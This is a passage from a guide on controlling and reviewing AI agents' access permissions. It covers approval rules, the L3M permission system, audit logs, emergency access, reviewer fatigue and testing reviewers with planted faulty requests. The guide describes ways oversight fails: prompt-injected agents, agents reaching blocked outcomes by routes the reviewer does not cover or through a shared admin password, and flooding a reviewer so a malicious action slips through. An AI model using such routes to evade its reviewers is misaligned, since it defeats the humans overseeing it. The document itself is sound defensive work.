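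Microsoft requires at least the Privileged Role Administrator role to change approval settings, so anyone who holds it could turn off approval, let a request through and turn approval back on. The other administrators could do much the same. Neither members of the requesting team nor agents should hold any of these roles. In a small company this may be impossible, so any change to an approval rule should at least alert someone who can't make such changes.

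### Agents that can grant access to other agents

The administrator problem is different when agents hand out permissions. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that stores each agent's permissions in a record the agent can't write to. An agent can start a "child" agent and share its own permissions with the child, but it can't grant itself any. If it requests permissions for the child that it doesn't hold, the system refuses the whole request instead of granting part of it.

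The researchers wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language in which they could also prove mathematical statements about the code. The properties they proved include the ban on agents granting themselves access. L3M also ties some approvals to exact content. When a person approves a build file, which contains commands for assembling a program, the system stores a digest of the file, and any edit cancels the approval.

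When L3M can neither undo a tool call nor limit it in advance, it first has a second model review the call. A person decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a short exchange. If the reviewer model doesn't respond, the system treats that as an objection. If nobody is present to settle the disagreement, the system rejects the call by default.

Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker has already taken control of the model through text it read, and ask what the model could then do. This is a useful test for any permission system, but their proofs cover individual checks, not the system as a whole. They also describe one broad permission, called "wild", that gives an agent a command shell outside the sandbox. An agent with that permission could change its own grants unless the review of its command stopped it.

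L3M doesn't separate duties among people. It trusts whoever writes the first grant and answers the later requests, and one person can do both. An organisation using L3M would need someone else to approve the first grant, because every permission that agents pass on ultimately comes from a grant that a person wrote.

### Routes the reviewer does not cover

Even a well-protected approval fails if the agent can get the same result another way. Chen and colleagues score each outcome by the size of the smallest group of parties that can bring it about. If ten routes to deleting a file need a reviewer and one doesn't, the score is one, because the agent can delete the file alone. A control therefore helps only if it closes a route or adds a required party, and it has to cover every route that matters.

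Google's Gemini CLI uses both approaches. Its planning mode removes the command shell and cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. In its default mode, the user must confirm 473 of the 552, and turning on the reviewer model adds another required party to nearly all of them. But the agent can still cause 11 outcomes on its own, because they happen before the action reaches the reviewer model.

An L3M child that receives its parent's permission to change a database can act alone, like the agents that Codex starts. Limiting what the child can do is valuable, but the child doesn't check its parent.

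The shop's migration agent may also have a route that the approval check does not cover. The engineering team originally wanted the agent to use a shared deployment account. If that account has an administrator role and the agent can read its password, the agent can delete tables without using the migration program. The server owner should query the database for every account that can delete a table, and find out who or what can use each one. For each unnecessary route, the owner can remove the permission or change the password.

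### Keeping a log the requester cannot change

For an auditor to check the agent's access, each log entry should identify the requester, anyone who instructed an agent to make the request, the reviewer, the digest of the approved content and the expiry date. It should also record the permission that actually took effect. The engineering team may read these entries, but it shouldn't be able to edit them, delete them or turn logging off.

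L3M writes a record before an action leaves the system, so a crash can't leave an action unrecorded. If software writes the record only afterwards, an agent that crashes the server might also prevent any record of the action that caused the crash.

Preventing deletion doesn't guarantee a complete log. In Jing's system, entries disappeared when several processes wrote at the same time. The log lost 9.66% of its entries with two processes and 31.32% with eight. Making the processes take turns eliminated the loss in the tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software also skipped damaged entries without warning when it read the log. The shop can look for missing entries by comparing the number of migrations in the log with the number the database recorded.

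An auditor also needs to know how long the records last. Google Cloud deletes a finished grant from Privileged Access Manager after 30 days, but keeps the events in its separate audit logs for longer. An auditor who checked the list of grants every three months, and not the logs, would miss most of the grants.

### Emergency access

If the orders database stops accepting new orders at 3 a.m. while the server owner is asleep, an engineer needs emergency access without waiting for approval. Google Cloud lets an administrator create an entitlement for this that requires a written reason but no approval. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, a guide for engineers at a marketing software company, describes a similar arrangement in which engineers need a colleague or manager to sign off during business hours but get full access without approval while on call. In both cases the access is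 temporary and leaves a record.

The shop could adopt these rules:

- **Who may use it:** only the engineers on that night's on-call list. An agent can recommend emergency access but can't invoke it, because a prompt injection could persuade it that there is an emergency.
- **Time limit:** 60 minutes. If the outage lasts longer, the engineer has to wake a second person to approve an extension.
- **Alert:** an immediate message to the server owner and the security team, giving the engineer's name and reason.
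- **Automatic removal:** the cloud service removes the role when time runs out, and a separate check confirms that it has gone.
- **Next-day review:** the server owner examines what the engineer did, unless the server owner took part. In that case, someone else does it.

The emergency role should not include control over the log, the alerts or the approval rules. Google Cloud lets certain administrators disable notifications, so the shop should also send the alert from a system that the on-call engineers don't control. Letting administrators bypass GitHub's rules is a poor substitute for the emergency role because the bypass has no time limit. The shop can disallow the bypass once the emergency role works.

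The reviewer should compare permissions from before and after the outage, because removing a role doesn't undo what someone did with it. Suppose the engineer gave the migration agent a new administrator password to help with the repair. The engineer's role ends at 4 a.m., but the agent's password still works the next morning. The server owner should cancel the password at once, and the team should submit an ordinary request if it wants the agent to keep any of that access.

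## Checking that the review works

Software can require approval from someone other than the requester, but it can't make that person read the request. A reviewer who examined the first ten requests closely may skim the hundredth, and the two approvals will look the same in the log.

### How review decays

Five kinds of failure leave signs in records that most organisations can easily keep.

| Failure | Sign | What to check |
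|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Decisions within seconds of opening a request, and almost no refusals | Whether the reviewer looked at the permission settings |
| Overload | A growing queue and longer waits | How many requests each reviewer gets, and how long a proper review takes |
| Split requests | Several requests for one agent, each just below the limit for independent review | What the requests add up to |
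| Permanent exceptions | Exceptions with no end date, or that someone renews every time | Why the normal rule doesn't fit |
| Grants that outlive their task | Permissions that nobody has used for weeks, or whose owner has left | Whether the task still exists |

Rushed reviews can hide a shortage of reviewer time. Suppose a company gets 40 access requests a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, so the reviews need 10 hours a day. A single reviewer with six free hours can finish 24, so the queue grows by 16 a day and reaches 80 after a five-day week. A request that arrives then will wait more than three working days. The reviewer could stop the queue from growing by spending nine minutes on each request instead of 15. Waiting times would then look acceptable, even though every review was rushed.

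A second reviewer or fewer requests would solve this. If written rules could settle half of the 40 requests, reviewing the other 20 would take five hours.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used a simulation to show how sending more decisions to a tired reviewer could make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called its capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending the reviewer all 125 test actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% of actions that an automatic filter rated riskiest let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

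Both figures are high because Turan chose mostly hard cases and the filter was weak. The simulation involved no people, and its result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, so an organisation can't use it to work out how many reviews are too many. It does show one way to attack the review. In the model, an attacker who put 50 harmless actions ahead of a malicious one had a 40% chance of getting the malicious one approved if the filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and no chance if the filter sent 26%.

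### Evidence of approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers also suggests that attention fades during a session. Testers refused a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time overall. The rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

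*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either, since 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents did so, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.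 An organisation therefore shouldn't expect a warning email to improve its reviews.

Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve carelessly for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people review better when they have something concrete to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of harm to files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

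### Why a high approval rate proves little

A high approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching faults, because nearly all the requests may be good. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are faulty. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests, one who catches half the faults would approve 99.5%, and one who approves requests without reading them would approve 100%.

Anthropic's 97% figure is ambiguous in the same way, and the company acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. The experiment is much better evidence of carelessness because the researchers knew that every planted command was dangerous.

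A rising approval rate is also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's observation period to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

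Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation for the rising approval, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments. All the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They acknowledge that rising approval would be reasonable if the agents had improved.

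One proposal is to check long runs of approvals by a single reviewer. This is a sensible way to choose which decisions to re-examine, but a long run is weak evidence of carelessness when faulty requests are rare.

### From single prompts to standing grants

Most of this evidence concerns single actions, often approved in the middle of other work, so it applies only partly to reviews of standing grants. A database server's owner reviewing a migration agent's access might see two requests a week and has test results to read, so they should be less likely to approve automatically.

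People also say they are more careful when more is at stake. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default, but 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully. These answers are self-reported, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* gives a reason to doubt them. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

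The pull request study is a closer match because the reviewers were examining a finished proposal. Its main lesson for permission reviews is that a request may spend two days in a queue and still get only a minute of attention. In the study, the median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, while comments fell.

### DORA's evidence against outside approval

A slow review is hard to justify if it doesn't make changes safer. DORA, a software delivery research programme that is now part of Google Cloud, found that approval from outside the team was associated with worse results.

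DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people who worked in or closely with technology. It grouped their teams into elite, high, medium and low performers using four measures: how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach production, what share of changes cause a failure, and how long the team takes to restore service after a failure. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required approval for significant changes from a senior manager or an outside body, usually a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes).

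DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data supported the idea that extra approvals slow teams down and lead them to release larger batches less often, with more failures. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

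The survey can't establish that approval boards caused the poor performance. Respondents answered only once, and DORA says organisations often add approvals in response to failed releases, so the failures may have come first. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse and may be more likely to have boards, although DORA attributes their performance partly to heavy processes. The respondents came through mailing lists, social media and personal networks, so most already knew about modern delivery methods. Because time to production is one of the four measures, any approval that takes time can lower a team's score, even if it prevents harm.

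These limits don't make the result evidence for approval boards. If the boards were preventing many failures, one might expect the survey to have found some sign of it.

DORA's later work on AI-assisted development gives reasons for more and faster checking. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (DORA, 2025) reports that 30% of survey respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the main finding as higher throughput, often with reduced stability. According to Google Cloud, a larger volume of changes leads to instability unless a team has strong controls, such as automated tests and fast feedback.

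In its study of the returns from AI, DORA also warns about delay. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), a Japanese report on the study, testing and change approval become bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster, and both need to expand to keep up. An organisation that adds agents without adding review capacity should expect the queue described above.

### Peer review instead of an approval board

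DORA agrees that nobody should control a process from end to end, and recommends that a teammate approve each change during code review. It would also add automatic limits, such as blocking any change that raises computing costs past a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. Google Cloud's list of DORA's recommended practices still includes replacing heavyweight approval with peer review.

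This advice fits an ordinary review, where the reviewer may be a teammate, but it is harder to reconcile with an independent review, where the reviewer comes from outside the requester's team. A server owner who has to approve the migration agent's access is an outside approver, so DORA's objection partly applies.

The main difference is how many changes have to wait. Suppose an online shop releases 500 changes a month, and ten of them widen an agent's access. A weekly review board would delay each change by about three and a half days on average, or 1,750 days in total. If only the ten permission changes need the server owner's review, and the owner answers each within half a day, the total is at most five days. The other 490 changes can go out in small batches after a teammate reviews them.

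The server owner also works in the same pull request as the team and knows the database, while a board member may know little about it. A rule covering every AI-assisted change, like the one the Financial Times reported at Amazon, which Amazon denied, would be much closer to what DORA criticises.

DORA's measures also leave out much of the harm that permission reviews are meant to prevent. A change counts as failed if it degrades the service and someone has to repair it. A support agent with access to every customer's records doesn't degrade the service, and the shop may notice nothing until the data leaks. So the lack of a link between formal approval and failed changes is weak evidence about whether reviewers catch excess access.

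The shop should still act on the objection by publishing its rules and response times, because respondents whose organisations had a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. It should also measure what its reviews catch, so that it can drop those that catch too little to justify the delay.

### Faulty requests as a test

The most direct measure is to send reviewers requests with known faults and count how many they refuse. Someone outside both the requesting and reviewing teams should write these requests and submit them through the usual channel. Approving one must have no effect, so the request might name a credential that doesn't work. Anthropic's researchers took a similar precaution by changing only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran the dangerous command.

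The faults should resemble real ones:

- an administrator role with the description "read-only"
- a grant with no end date
- a row limit that applies to each command instead of the whole task
- a skill whose files have changed since the last review.

Reviewers should know that the shop runs such tests, but not which requests are tests. The shop should also count how many sound requests reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refused every request would catch every fault.

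Suppose the reviewers catch 14 of 20 faulty requests, or 70%. Twenty is a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.7), n is the number of tests (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 66.8% plus or minus 18.7 percentage points, or about 48% to 85%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), can be badly misleading for small samples. If the reviewers caught all 20, the simpler formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from about 84% to 100%.

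The shop can conclude that its reviewers probably catch at least about half of such faults, but not that they catch most of them. The difference affects which reviews are worth doing, since a review that catches 85% of faults prevents nearly twice as much loss as one that catches 48%. If the reviewers had caught 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%.

Small samples also make trends hard to see. If the reviewers caught 11 of 20 the next quarter, the rate would fall from 70% to 55%, but the new interval would be about 34% to 74%, which overlaps heavily with the old one. The shop should investigate the drop without assuming that the reviewers have become worse.

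Reviewing twenty tests at 15 minutes each takes five hours. A company that receives 40 requests a day could easily hide the tests among the roughly 2,500 requests it gets in a quarter. A company that receives ten requests a month might send only one test a month, and would then need 20 months to complete all twenty.

The six missed requests may be more useful than the percentage. If five of them hid the extra access in a script that the reviewer didn't open, the shop can change the request form to show what the credential can do.

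The 70% catch rate also applies only to faults like those in the test. People tend to invent faults they know how to spot, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of real ones.

### Four other measures

**Sampled re-review** is a check for real faults that the first reviewer missed. Each month, a second reviewer examines a random sample of approved requests without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. If 3 of 50 turn out to be faulty, the estimated fault rate among approved requests is 6%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 16%. Reasonable people differ about risk, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). A third person should settle each disagreement before it counts as a fault.

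**Time to decision** should be split into waiting time and reading time, which the shop can measure by recording when the request arrived, when the reviewer opened it and when they decided. A long wait is a sign that reviewers are overloaded, and an approval 20 seconds after opening a 200-line permissions file is a sign that nobody read it. The figures are most useful if reviewers don't have a target to meet, since they could meet a reading-time target by leaving the file open without reading it.

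Unused permissions suggest that reviewers approved more than the task needed. If an agent has used only 4 of its 12 permissions in 90 days, someone should ask why it has the other 8, though some may be for rare events. Permissions the agent does use may also be unnecessary, if it could have done the task without them.

**Incidents traced to approved grants** measure actual harm, but there should be too few to show a trend. For each incident, the organization can record whether a reviewer approved the access as it stood at the time, the access changed after approval, or nobody reviewed it. In the first case, the review itself needs work. In the other two, the problem is in the software that enforces approval or in the rules about which changes need it.

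Several of these measures depend on logs that many teams don't keep. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 41 of the 203 developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

When the measures point to fatigue, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and showing them their approval rates next to data on later defects. Rotation would take some permission reviews away from the server owner, who was chosen partly for their knowledge of the database. Alternating the owner with a trained deputy would keep most of that knowledge.

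### Periodic review and removal of access

Even a careful approval can become outdated. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends combining automated scans with regular reviews by people. Software can check every agent's role each day, but it can't determine whether an unused permission is for work planned for next month. AWS warns that nobody acts on the findings when scans are used alone, and that manual reviews alone happen too rarely.

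On AWS, the process works as follows:

1. A tool called IAM Access Analyzer scans agents' roles for access that is too broad. It also uses activity logs to find permissions that nobody has used.
2. A team goes through the findings every week, starting with the most severe, and turns them into tasks for someone to complete.
3. Other software alerts the security team as soon as anyone changes an agent's permissions, so an unauthorised change doesn't go unnoticed until the next review.
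4. At longer intervals, people hold a formal review of each agent's access, record what they found and removed, and sign off the result.

AWS advises basing the interval between formal reviews on risk. Agents with broad permissions or write access to production data need frequent reviews, while those that only give out low-risk information need fewer. AWS advises against relying on an annual review or using the same schedule for every agent, but it leaves the exact intervals to the organisation. The shop might review its migration agent every month and an agent that answers questions about opening hours twice a year.

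Suppose the log shows that the shop's support agent hasn't read the "delivery town" field in 90 days. The data owner can remove the agent's access to the field, and staff can answer the occasional question about it. Access that is needed rarely but regularly is harder to decide on. For example, an agent that prepares the annual tax return may use its access to payroll totals for two weeks each January. Granting that access again each year takes one short review, and the agent goes without it for the other 50 weeks.

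The shop should disable access before deleting it. If nothing breaks within two weeks, an administrator can delete the credential. If something breaks, restoring access requires the usual review, so it is best to disable access when a reviewer is available. The same process applies to temporary exceptions, including anything an engineer granted under emergency access.

Convenience can also turn an exception into a permanent rule. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each exception should therefore have an owner and expire on a set date unless someone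 renews it.

Periodic reviews can also become less careful over time. An owner who gets a list of 200 permissions every quarter may approve them all without checking. A shorter list, with unused and high-risk permissions first, makes this less likely. The shop can test for it by adding an entry for an agent it has already retired and seeing whether the owner asks for the entry to be removed.
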